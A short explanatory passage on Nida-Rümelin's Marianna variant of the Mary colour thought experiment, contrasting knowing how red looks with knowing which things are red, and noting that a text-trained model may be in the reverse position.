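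The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin described another case that separates the two kinds of knowledge. Marianna, like Mary, has grown up without seeing colours. She moves to a room with coloured patches on the walls but no tomatoes, grass or anything else whose colour she has learned about. She sees red for the first time and can remember how it looks, but she does not know that it is red, or that tomatoes look like that. A model trained on text may be in the opposite position, since it can state that tomatoes are red but may have no experience to connect with the word "red".

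Mary could have learned from a black-and-white atlas in her room that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. Seeing the city in colour would not have made her know this any better, because it is not a fact about how anything looks or feels.
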